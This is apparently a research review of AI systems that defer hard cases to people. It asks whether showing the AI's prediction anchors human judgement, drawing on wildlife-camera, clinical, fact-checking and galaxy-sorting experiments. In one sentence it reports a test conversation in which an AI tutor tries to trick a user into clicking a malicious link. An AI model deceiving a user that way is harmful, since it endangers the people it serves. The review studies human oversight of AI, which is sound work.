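# Hiding AI predictions on deferred cases to reduce human anchoring

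## Deferral to humans and the influence of a displayed prediction

Some AI systems decide only some of the cases they receive and defer the rest to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people judged deferred cases more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, describe the harm from displaying the prediction as an anchoring effect, in which an answer seen first pulls a person's later judgement towards it.

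The usual reason for building such a system is to save labour. Bondi and colleagues worked with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, where someone has to check whether each picture contains an animal. They estimated that people would need about 302 hours to look through a month's images, but at most about three hours for the 1% that their system would defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a similar approach to content moderation on online platforms, in which an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

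### How a deferral system works

A classifier gives each case a score. For a camera image, the score is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an animal is present. A deferral rule compares the score with two limits. The system files the image as empty if the score is below the lower limit and as containing an animal if it is above the upper limit, without human review in either case. If the score is between the limits, the image goes to a person, whose answer is final. Bondi and colleagues set their limits with a grid search. For each pair of values, they computed the accuracy that the model and a set of recorded human labels would have reached together, then looked for the most accurate pair that kept the share of deferred images under a cap.

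C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a refusal carries a penalty of c, and the positive class has probability p. Choosing the more likely class then has an expected penalty of min(p, 1 − p), so the system should refuse when this exceeds c, or equivalently when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if p is above 0.8 and "negative" if p is below 0.2, and it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, but a trained model supplies only confidence scores estimated from data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying the rule to such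 scores, and designers commonly tune their thresholds on held-out cases instead.

Selective prediction, in the narrow sense, uses a fixed constraint instead of a penalty for each abstention. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two versions. A designer can cap the error rate among answered cases and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases that the system must answer (its coverage) and minimise the error among them. Neither version specifies what happens to the remaining cases. Bondi and colleagues use "selective prediction" more loosely, for any design in which an AI system answers some cases and abstains on others, and this report follows their usage from here on.

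Learning to defer takes the human's accuracy into account when training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* with a medical example. A model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind, so a rule based on the model's confidence alone would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the referral does harm, and the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the human has the same expected loss on every case. Mozannar and Sontag later showed that, when all mistakes are equally bad, the best possible rule is to defer if the human's probability of being right on the case is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely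 class.

### Team accuracy and its human term

Whatever rule does the sorting, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is a weighted average. If r is the deferral rate, then

team accuracy = (1 − r) × AI accuracy on kept cases + r × human accuracy on deferred cases.

This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss function, rewritten to count right answers instead of wrong ones. In an invented example, a system receives 10,000 images, keeps 9,000 and is right on 97% of those. On the 1,000 it defers, the AI alone would be right 60% of the time and people working alone 80%. Full automation would be right on 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 93.3% of all images, and the team on 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 95.3%. Suppose that showing the AI's prediction next to each deferred image lowers human accuracy there to 74%. The team's accuracy then drops to 94.7%, a loss of 60 of the 200 correct answers that deferral had gained.

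The deferral rate limits how much showing or hiding predictions on deferred cases can change team accuracy. At the 1% rate that Bondi and colleagues chose, a ten-point change in human accuracy on those cases changes team accuracy by a tenth of a point. Human accuracy on deferred cases should therefore not be read as a measure of team accuracy.

The AI's term is easy to obtain by running the model on held-out data, but the human term is harder, and researchers have mostly estimated it from judgements that people made without any AI present, or from simulations with no people at all. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box" and simulate one with a second classifier that has access to extra information. Mozannar and Sontag also use simulated experts, but in one experiment they draw on CIFAR10H, which has fifty crowdworker labels for each of several thousand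 small photographs. Their simulated expert picks one of an image's fifty labels at random and is right 95.2% of the time on average. Their best system classified 51.7% of the images itself, got 99.2% of those right and reached 96.3% accuracy overall. Putting these figures into the identity gives a human accuracy of roughly 93% on the deferred images, about two points below the average for all images.

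Recorded labels reflect the fact that cases an AI system finds hard tend to be hard for people as well, but they cannot capture how a person responds to being handed such a case. The crowdworkers behind CIFAR10H saw no deferral notice and no prediction, so using their labels means assuming that they would have answered the same way if they had. Bondi and colleagues make this objection to most earlier work on deferral, including studies that collected new labels from workers who did not know that an AI system had passed the images on. Ruggieri and Pugnana still made this assumption in 2025 by defining the human as a given function, and they knew of only one study, by Bondi and colleagues, on how selective prediction affects the people who receive the cases. Pesenti and colleagues count a handful, and add an experiment of their own in which the mix of deferred cases alone changed people's accuracy.

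The assumption is defensible on practical grounds, because expert labels are expensive and a designer comparing hundreds of candidate limits can reuse recorded labels but can't run a new experiment with human subjects for each limit. But an error in the human term affects both the final estimate and the choice of which cases to defer. Suppose the model is right on 77% of a group of images, and people score 80% on them without seeing its prediction. The rule of Mozannar and Sontag would defer those images. If people's score drops to 74% once the prediction is on the screen, those images should have been left to the model.

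### Anchoring, automation bias and overreliance

Anchoring, automation bias and overreliance all describe the influence of a displayed answer, and some authors use the terms almost interchangeably. Anchoring is the oldest of the three. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that exposure to an irrelevant number shifts people's later estimates towards it. Automation bias, a term from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who studied automated aids in settings such as aviation, is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Overreliance refers to the outcome. Microsoft's literature review *Overreliance on AI* says that it occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs.

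An example shows how anchoring, automation bias and overreliance differ. Suppose that 30% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, that a pathologist working alone would estimate 30%, and that a program displays 60%. If the pathologist examines the slide, adjusts down from 60% and stops at 45%, that is anchoring. If the pathologist enters 60% without examining the slide, that is automation bias. It is also overreliance, because the pathologist followed wrong advice. If the program had displayed 30% and the pathologist had entered it without looking, that would still be automation bias, but the record would be correct. A less skilled pathologist who examines the slide carefully, finds it ambiguous and accepts the program's 60% has overrelied despite checking.

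Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran almost this experiment. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. They measured automation bias by counting how often participants abandoned a correct first assessment for wrong advice, which happened at a rate of about 7%. For anchoring, they used the logic of the weight of advice, which divides how far a person's estimate moved by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. In the invented case it is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. Across participants, the AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the participant's own first one.

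Moving towards a displayed prediction is less clearly a bias than Rosbach and colleagues suggest. Tversky and Kahneman's anchors carried no information, whereas an AI estimate usually carries some, and in this experiment the AI improved performance overall. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that it is roughly rational to give well-meant, independent advice a weight of about 0.5, and other work finding that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Moving towards a prediction is an error when people give it more weight than it deserves. This is easier to argue for deferred cases, which the system defers because its predictions there are unreliable.

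In a yes-or-no task, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether a person looked carefully and was swayed by the displayed prediction or hardly looked. There is no intermediate answer between "animal" and "no animal", so the person's answer either flips or stays the same.

There is substantial evidence that people follow wrong automated advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 quantitative studies with 19,774 participants in all. In one of the starkest, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The review also includes studies that found no automation bias, in which the results were attributed to confirmation bias, and one in which participants followed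 advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. Because the review included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, it is a poor guide to how common the problem is. It also excluded conference papers, which make up much of the research on deferral. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

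People also make the opposite mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err "algorithm aversion". In the slide example, the pathologist would remember the program's error last week and stick to a mistaken 60 when it displayed a correct 30. What people say about an AI system does not reliably predict which mistake they will make. In another experiment in the review, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI below advice labelled as human, but still relied on it. One study found aversion mostly among people who knew little about AI, overreliance among those who knew a moderate amount, and the best balance among those who knew a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, reports less automation bias in the military sample and attributes this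 partly to training.

European law has so far addressed over-reliance on AI through awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is unusual for a regulation to name a psychological bias. Withholding the prediction is a blunter remedy because it leaves people no output to rely on.

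### What the person sees

For each deferred case, a designer decides whether to show the prediction and whether to show a deferral notice (a message that the AI has deferred). These two choices give four possible screens.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferral notice hidden** | The case alone | The case with an AI answer that looks like ordinary advice |
| **Deferral notice shown** | The case and a message that the AI deferred | The case, the message and the AI's answer |

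Showing people only the case comes closest to the conditions under which people produced the recorded labels, although the deferred cases still reach them as a concentrated run of difficult ones. With a deferral notice, the reader also learns that the case was hard for the system. The reader might then look more closely or might dismiss the system, which would be algorithm aversion if the prediction is also shown and is right.

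People are most likely to be misled when they see a prediction without a notice that the model deferred, because they judge a system by its overall record. The model that Bondi and colleagues used was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Someone who trusted its predictions on deferred images as much as the first figure warrants would trust them far too much. Adding the notice should correct this, provided people understand what it implies and can set aside an answer they have already read.

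Withholding the prediction until the person has answered is a partial solution to anchoring. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which participants who saw the AI's suggestion before deciding were significantly more likely to go along with incorrect suggestions. In another study, on medical diagnosis, showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but also made wrong advice more influential, while doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it.

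Hiding the prediction altogether withholds some useful information, because its 57.7% accuracy is better than chance. The loss looks small in this case, since 694 of the 1,297 deferred test images were empty, and a person who answered "no animal" every time would have been right on 53.5% of them.

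## The camera-trap experiment

Bondi and colleagues compared all four screens in one experiment, using photographs their system had deferred. The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About 70% of the pictures are empty, because heat or wind can set off a camera. In the others, the animal may be camouflaged, far away or half out of the frame. The experiment used the volunteers' consensus on whether a picture contained an animal as the right answer.

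Most of these pictures are easy. On the data the researchers used to tune their deferral rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%, so deferral could improve on the model alone by about two percentage points at most. The 1% of images the system defers are much harder, and in the experiment people did only moderately better on them than a coin toss.

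### Design

The researchers recruited 198 people through the online research platform Prolific and paid each a flat £7 for a task of 20 to 30 minutes. Participants learned what camera-trap images look like and read that an AI model would assist them and sometimes defer. They then practised on ten images with the model's help, and the model was right on nine.

Each participant then judged 80 new images, 20 on each of the four screens, on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The screen with neither message showed only the image's number above the image. The screen with both messages showed a line such as "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present".

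*Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by the paper's first author, Bondi-Kelly, breaks down the 80 images: 20 showed animals that the model had detected, 20 showed animals it had missed, 20 were empty scenes it had identified correctly, and 20 were empty scenes in which it had wrongly reported an animal. The model was therefore right on half of the images, which gave the researchers equal numbers of right and wrong predictions to compare. This balance also made the predictions less useful than they would be across all deferred images, where 57.7% were right.

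The system had deferred on all 80 images, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Participants who read that the model had deferred on half of the images could reasonably conclude that it had been confident about the rest. Predictions without a notice therefore seemed to be 90% accurate when they were actually 50% accurate.

### Accuracy on the four screens

People did best with the notice alone, getting 61.9% of those images right, against 58.4% with neither message. Accuracy was 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it, averaged over the screens with and without a prediction. It was 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it, averaged over the screens with and without the notice. All three differences are statistically significant (p = 0.003 for the prediction and p < 0.001 for the other two).

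Bondi and colleagues do not report the means for the two remaining screens, but they can be calculated from the averages. "Notice only" and "both" average 60.4%, so "both" must be 2 × 60.4 − 61.9 = 58.9%. Likewise, "prediction only" must be 2 × 57.4 − 58.4 = 56.4%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the two means are about 59% and 56.5%. The benefit of hiding the prediction was thus about three points when the notice was present and two when it was absent, and the difference between those benefits is not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

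The paper also reports that people who saw only the notice were right on 61.9% of the images, compared with 50% for the model. Most of that margin comes from how the researchers chose the images. With neither message, people were right on about 66% of the images that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Weighting these two figures by the shares of images the model got right and wrong in the full deferred set gives people an accuracy of about 59.6%, only two points above the model's 57.7%.

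### How the prediction lowered accuracy

To find out whether people used the predictions at all, the researchers computed a conformity score. For each image, they took the share of people who agreed with the model when they saw its prediction without a notice, and subtracted the share who agreed when they saw neither. The average was 0.08, meaning that eight more people in every hundred agreed with the model when they saw its prediction. It was 0.116 for judgements people made with low confidence and 0.045 for those made with high confidence. Because the score compares different people looking at the same image, it measures only net movement. If ten people in a hundred moved towards the model and two moved away, the score would still be 0.08.

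Conformity hurt accuracy only where the model was wrong. Showing its prediction without a notice lowered accuracy by 8.7 points in those cases, from about chance to 41.9%, and raised it by 5.1 points where the model was right. There were equal numbers of each, so accuracy fell by 1.8 points overall.

Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the overlap between human and model errors. When shown neither message, people already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it classified correctly, so showing them a correct prediction could improve few answers. They agreed on only 44.9% of the images it classified incorrectly, so showing them the prediction could change more answers, always for the worse.

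The researchers also say that participants followed wrong predictions more than right ones, but their figures can be explained without this difference. Suppose a fixed fraction of the people who would otherwise disagree with a prediction adopt it when they see it. Where the model was right, 30.4% disagreed without seeing the prediction, and showing it raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so the fraction is 17%. Where the model was wrong, 55.1% disagreed and accuracy fell by 8.7 points, so the fraction is 16%. Participants seem to have adopted right and wrong predictions at the same rate, about one time in six, because they could not tell them apart. With a sufficiently accurate model, the same behaviour would have raised their accuracy.

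Labelling errors may account for some of the overlap. The cameras often take pictures in bursts of three, and volunteers gave one label to the whole burst, even if the animal had left by the last picture. In a random sample of 400 pictures, the researchers found three empty ones labelled as containing animals. The rate is low, but such pictures would be concentrated among the model's apparent misses. A person who followed the model's correct "no animal" on one of them would be counted as misled.

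When no notice appeared, the prediction clearly influenced people's answers, especially when they were unsure. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would sensible use of advice, since the model had been right on nine of the ten practice images. Given that record, changing one's mind in one disagreement out of six is rather cautious.

### Why the notice helped

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who read the notice took it to mean the image was difficult and so concentrated harder. This is a guess, since they did not analyse how long people spent on each image. They recommend that later studies record these times.

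People may instead have looked at the deferred images with ordinary care and relaxed on the others, assuming that the model could handle those. That would also fit the same numbers. They were paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to take more care. In a working system, people would see only deferred images and would have no apparently easy ones to relax on. If relaxation explains the 3.5-point difference between "notice only" and "neither", much of it could disappear in use. Even if concentration explains it, a message that appears on every image may soon lose its effect.

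### Anchoring when the notice is present

The case for hiding predictions in a system that already tells people about deferral depends on how "both" compares with "notice only". The paper does not report a direct comparison of these two screens. If anchoring caused the three-point loss, showing the prediction should have helped people on images the model got right and hurt them more on images it got wrong, as it did without the notice.

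The published statistics allow a test. The researchers ran an analysis of variance with three factors: whether the notice appeared, whether the prediction appeared and whether the model was right. The analysis gives an F-value for each factor and each combination of factors. The F-value is the square of the estimated difference divided by its squared standard error.

Without the notice, the prediction's effect was 5.1 − (−8.7) = 13.8 points higher on images the model got right than on images it got wrong. G is the same gap with the notice present, and anchoring would make it positive. The interaction between prediction and model correctness averages over the two notice settings, so it depends on 13.8 + G. The three-way interaction measures how much the notice changes the gap, so it depends on 13.8 − G. If G were positive and the standard errors were similar, the two-way interaction would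 have the larger F-value. But its F-value is 12.5, while the three-way interaction's is 54.8.

Setting the ratio of the two quantities equal to the square root of 12.5/54.8 gives

(13.8 + G) / (13.8 − G) ≈ 0.48, so G ≈ −4.9 points.

The prediction's effects on images the model got right and images it got wrong must also add up to twice the overall difference between the screens, or 2 × (59 − 61.9) = −5.8 points. Together, these two conditions imply a loss of about 5 points where the model was right and about half a point where it was wrong.

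| Screen | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% | 66% | 51% |
| Prediction only | 56.5% | 71% | 42% |
| Notice only | 61.9% | about 73% | about 51% |
| Both | 59% | about 68% | about 50% |

The split figures in the last two rows are inferred from the F-values, an inference Bondi and colleagues do not make. The figures for "neither" follow from the effects of the prediction given above. They also match two results, 66.3% and 50.5%, that the paper describes as pooled from "neither" and "notice only". The paper probably mislabels these results, because they average 58.4%, which is the mean for "neither" alone, while the pooled mean is 60.2%.

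The assumption of similar standard errors looks reasonable. Dividing the two main effects by the square roots of their F-values gives standard errors of 0.7 points for the notice and 0.8 for the prediction. G would be zero only if one interaction's standard error were about twice the other's. The equation has a second solution, in which the first quantity is negative, but it would put accuracy with the notice alone at about 42% on the images the model got wrong. The researchers report that people were at chance on those images on every screen except "prediction only", which rules this solution out. Their finding also supports the inference directly, because strong anchoring on the "both" screen would have pushed accuracy there below chance. The researchers have put aggregated data online, which could be used to check the inference directly.

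Hiding the prediction helped in this experiment, but probably not by removing an anchor. People who knew that the model had deferred were hardly misled by its wrong predictions, but they did worse on images where its prediction was right. They may have discounted the prediction, reading "deferred, but predicts no animal" as a reason to suspect an animal. Or the second message may have distracted them and cancelled the extra care that the notice had produced. The table fits this second explanation equally well, because the results for "both" are close to those for "neither" in every column.

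### Limits of the experiment

By the time participants saw the screen with neither message, they had practised with the model and knew that it sometimes deferred, so this screen was not a true baseline without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, avoided this problem in a study of clinicians by giving them their first three cases before introducing any AI system.

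The assignment of images to screens is a less obvious weakness. The researchers assigned images to screens at random four times and gave each assignment to about 50 people. If the four draws were independent, each image had a (3/4)⁴ = 32% chance of never appearing on a particular screen, and one screen could have received easier images than another by luck. The paper's description of the conformity score implies that every image appeared both with neither message and with the prediction alone, which would require deliberate balancing.

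This matters because the images varied widely in difficulty. When the researchers treated images as the unit of analysis, the gap of nearly 16 points between images the model got right and images it got wrong only just reached significance. The much smaller differences between screens have lower p-values because the main analysis treats participants as the unit. That analysis shows that other participants would probably respond similarly to the same images in the same assignments, but it is weaker evidence about a new set of images. Jabbour and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for variation among cases as well as among people. The inference about "both" and "notice only" has the same weakness as the results it comes from.

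The participants were also members of the public, whereas a conservation project might send its deferred images to specialists. The researchers gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti images. Both did better with the notice, but the combined effect of the notice and the prediction differed slightly between them. These results are weak evidence, because with 20 images per screen, one answer changes an expert's score by five percentage points.

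Participants also could not choose whether to see a prediction. Two user studies in *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people follow predictions more when they ask for them than when a system supplies them automatically. An interface with a button for revealing the prediction might therefore produce conformity above 0.08. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the benefit they found from the notice and the harm they found from the prediction will hold across other datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise.

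The system defers 1% of images, so a gain of 3.5 percentage points on deferred images raises team accuracy by only 0.035 points. For a project that collects 109,000 images a month, as the researchers assumed, that is about 38 more correct answers a month.

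## Later experiments with clinicians, fact-checkers and volunteers

The camera-trap participants answered one question per image, so the AI's prediction was either shown or hidden. A clinician often has several questions about one patient, and an AI system may be reliable on only some of them. Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

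### Hiding some predictions and showing others

Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients. An AI tool estimated the probability that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure. All clinicians handled the first three cases without the tool. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all three estimates and 134 to see a version that hid the unreliable ones and displayed a notice that the tool deferred to the clinician on those conditions. Because the second version both hid estimates and added a notice, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

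The table gives results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment accuracy** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Missed treatments (false negatives)** | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Unneeded treatments (false positives)** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Diagnostic accuracy** | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| **Missed diagnoses** | 39% | 44% | 46% |
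| **False diagnoses** | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who saw an incorrect prediction that a condition was absent missed about as many treatments as clinicians who saw only that the AI had deferred.

One possible explanation is that clinicians read "defers" as "absent", even though they had to pass a question on its meaning. This misreading would make them diagnose the condition less often whether or not the patient had it, so missed diagnoses would rise and false ones would fall. The diagnostic figures show both changes, although neither is statistically significant. The treatment figures fit less well, because missed treatments rose while unneeded ones stayed at their original level. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, in which conditions with a visible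 estimate come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. Either mistake is easier to make when some estimates are visible and others are missing.

Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). This is consistent with Bondi and colleagues' guess that a deferral notice makes a case seem difficult. Here, though, seeing the cases as harder did not make clinicians more accurate than they were without AI.

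The experiment was a favourable test of hiding, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only 10% of these. A working system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would also withhold many correct predictions.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later decline. Comparing the two groups that used the tool avoids this problem, but the researchers tested significance only against the cases without AI. They found a significant rise in missed treatments when the tool deferred, and no significant difference in overall treatment accuracy. They report no test of the five-point gain from withholding predictions.

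Both groups saw the remaining 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time. With the tool, treatment accuracy on these cases rose from 76% to 81% in the group that saw everything and to 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighting the results for both sets of predictions by their size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the unreliable ones withheld.

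### Showing evidence without a verdict

Some AI systems produce material that a person can use without seeing the system's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system built at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim in a sentence and gives a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, discarded badly formatted outputs, and defined confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed on the verdict.

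People rated the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers then gave separate groups of online workers different parts of the AI's output. The next table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
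|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing from the AI** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and selected evidence** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts** | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is not in the paper but can be calculated from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy. Raters who saw the verdicts and reasoning gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and evidence gained eight points where it was right and lost none where it was wrong.

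When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only an overall verdict and a confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters. A low score and a deferral notice both indicate uncertainty, yet people in the camera-trap experiment seemed to follow few wrong predictions when they saw a notice. The wording may explain the difference, since a confidence of 60% still implies that the verdict is more likely right than wrong, whereas a deferral notice does not endorse the AI's answer.

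The verdicts misled raters on some sentences but did not lower accuracy overall. Every display with reasoning or verdicts, except one that gave arguments for both verdicts, led to slightly higher average accuracy than no assistance, but none of these gains was significant. The argument for showing evidence alone therefore depends more on how much the evidence helps than on avoiding harm from the verdict.

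Evidence can help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find a relevant quotation but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters also spent longer on each sentence when they saw evidence, which might explain some of the improvement. But raters who saw search results without selected evidence took the longest and scored only 68.7%, so extra time probably doesn't explain all of it.

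The gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the nine comparisons with the unaided group. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that was not significant.

Jain and colleagues also measured team accuracy. In a further round with evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave a team accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided votes and 87.7% for the AI alone. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total, so a 13-point improvement over unaided votes on them adds about two points to team accuracy.

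Much of this improvement may have come from practice. The unaided votes came from the first round, while the later round with evidence was open to people who had already taken part. In a third round, unaided raters were individually right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer helped significantly. Team accuracy was 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% with evidence. Showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence score now lowered individual accuracy significantly, to 70.0%. The raters had improved while the AI had not, so its verdicts were less useful to them.

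### When people are weaker than the AI

People can be worse than the AI on the cases it defers, like the doctor in the melanoma example. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on such cases in reading comprehension, specialist science, logic puzzles, factual research and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and individual people 28.4%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%.

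Most of the gain came from the 46 questions that the model had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but this change was not significant. When the model's main answer was wrong, participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues treat as overreliance. But the second suggestion was sometimes right, and participants would have answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly without suggestions, so wrong suggestions could replace few correct answers.

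The suggestions misled people on some questions. The researchers examined the 191 low-confidence questions from which they had drawn the 122. On 15 of the 191, both suggestions were wrong and so was the majority of participants, although the unaided majority had been right. On 24 others, the majority adopted a correct suggestion where the unaided majority had been wrong. On some logic and science questions, participants failed to choose the second suggestion even though it was correct. Xu and colleagues suggest that they had anchored on the first. It would also be reasonable for participants to favour the first suggestion if they took it to be the model's preferred answer.

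The suggestions helped much less when several people voted on each question. Majority accuracy was 35.2% without suggestions and 38.5% with them, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 9.9 for individuals. Voting raised accuracy by almost seven points among people without suggestions but by only 0.2 points among people with them. A likely reason is that people who see the same suggestions make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot cancel out.

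Showing raters only evidence may keep their answers more independent. In the fact-checking round where raters saw only search results and evidence, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. The comparison is rough because those raters had an easier task, which makes voting more effective. Still, when a project collects several human answers per case, gains in individual accuracy may not carry over to the vote.

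The study's comparison between showing and hiding AI suggestions has other weaknesses. The group that saw suggestions had only 46 people. People in every group could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so some answers counted as unaided may have involved AI. With the best way of combining human and AI answers, team accuracy on all 952 test questions was 69.3% whether or not people saw suggestions on the low-confidence questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

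Xu and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones. People answered those on which the model had low confidence, and the model then combined the answers. This failed on all 17 questions about deceptive assistants. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini divided the problem into ten questions about gardening. People had no wrong verdict to follow, but they were never asked about the tutor's behaviour.

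### Influence through the choice of cases

An AI system that shows no prediction still determines which cases a person sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether this selection affects accuracy by asking 226 paid online participants to sort galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. The images came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. Each participant judged 150 images and read that an AI model had decided it was better to involve a person, but saw no predictions. One group received equal numbers of both classes, another received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 90% non-smooth ones.

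Participants did worse on whichever class was common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the classes were balanced, 62% when smooth galaxies were common and 79% when they were rare. The published averages imply a similar pattern for non-smooth galaxies, with about 78% correct in the balanced group and 65% when they were common. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group but about 65% in the other two, because most of the images in those groups belonged to the class participants did worse on.

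The participants seem to have kept their answers too close to an even split. They had not become much worse at telling the two classes apart, since they gained about as much accuracy on the rare class as they lost on the common one. Judging from the accuracy figures, the group with 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. Pesenti and colleagues call this tendency a test-taker's effect, after students who doubt a correct answer on a multiple-choice test because they have already chosen the same letter several times in a row. It is the opposite of the prevalence effect known from baggage screening, in which people miss dangerous objects because they rarely see any.

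To examine this explanation, the researchers looked at trials where participants switched answers. In the two unbalanced groups, a switch was less likely to be correct after a longer run of identical answers. This supports the explanation less than it appears to, because a long run usually consists of answers for the common class. The next switch is therefore usually to the rare class, which is more likely to be wrong whatever the participant's reason for switching.

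A 90/10 mix can arise in practice. When the researchers trained deferral systems on galaxy data in which one class was scarce, two of the three methods drew about 90% of their deferred images from that class. A designer could warn people that the mix may be uneven, but Pesenti and colleagues did not test such a warning. They also had no group that saw predictions and no group that received the 90/10 mix without hearing about an AI. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether hiding predictions is better than showing them, or whether mentioning deferral contributed to the effect.

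### Comparing the designs

The other three experiments tested people with and without the AI's answers. The final table orders these experiments by how well the AI performed relative to unaided people on the difficult cases.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People shown AI answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jabbour and colleagues** | 62% | 10% | 50% | −12 points |
| **Jain and colleagues** | 67.3% | 60.5% | 69.8% | +2.5 points |
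| **Xu and colleagues** | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

Showing answers helped more when the AI was stronger relative to the people. The camera-trap result is broadly consistent with this, since people there were about eight points better than the model and lost about two points when they saw its predictions without a notice. However, the experiments also differ in many ways other than relative skill, and the AI's accuracy in the clinical experiment was very low because the researchers deliberately selected cases it got wrong.

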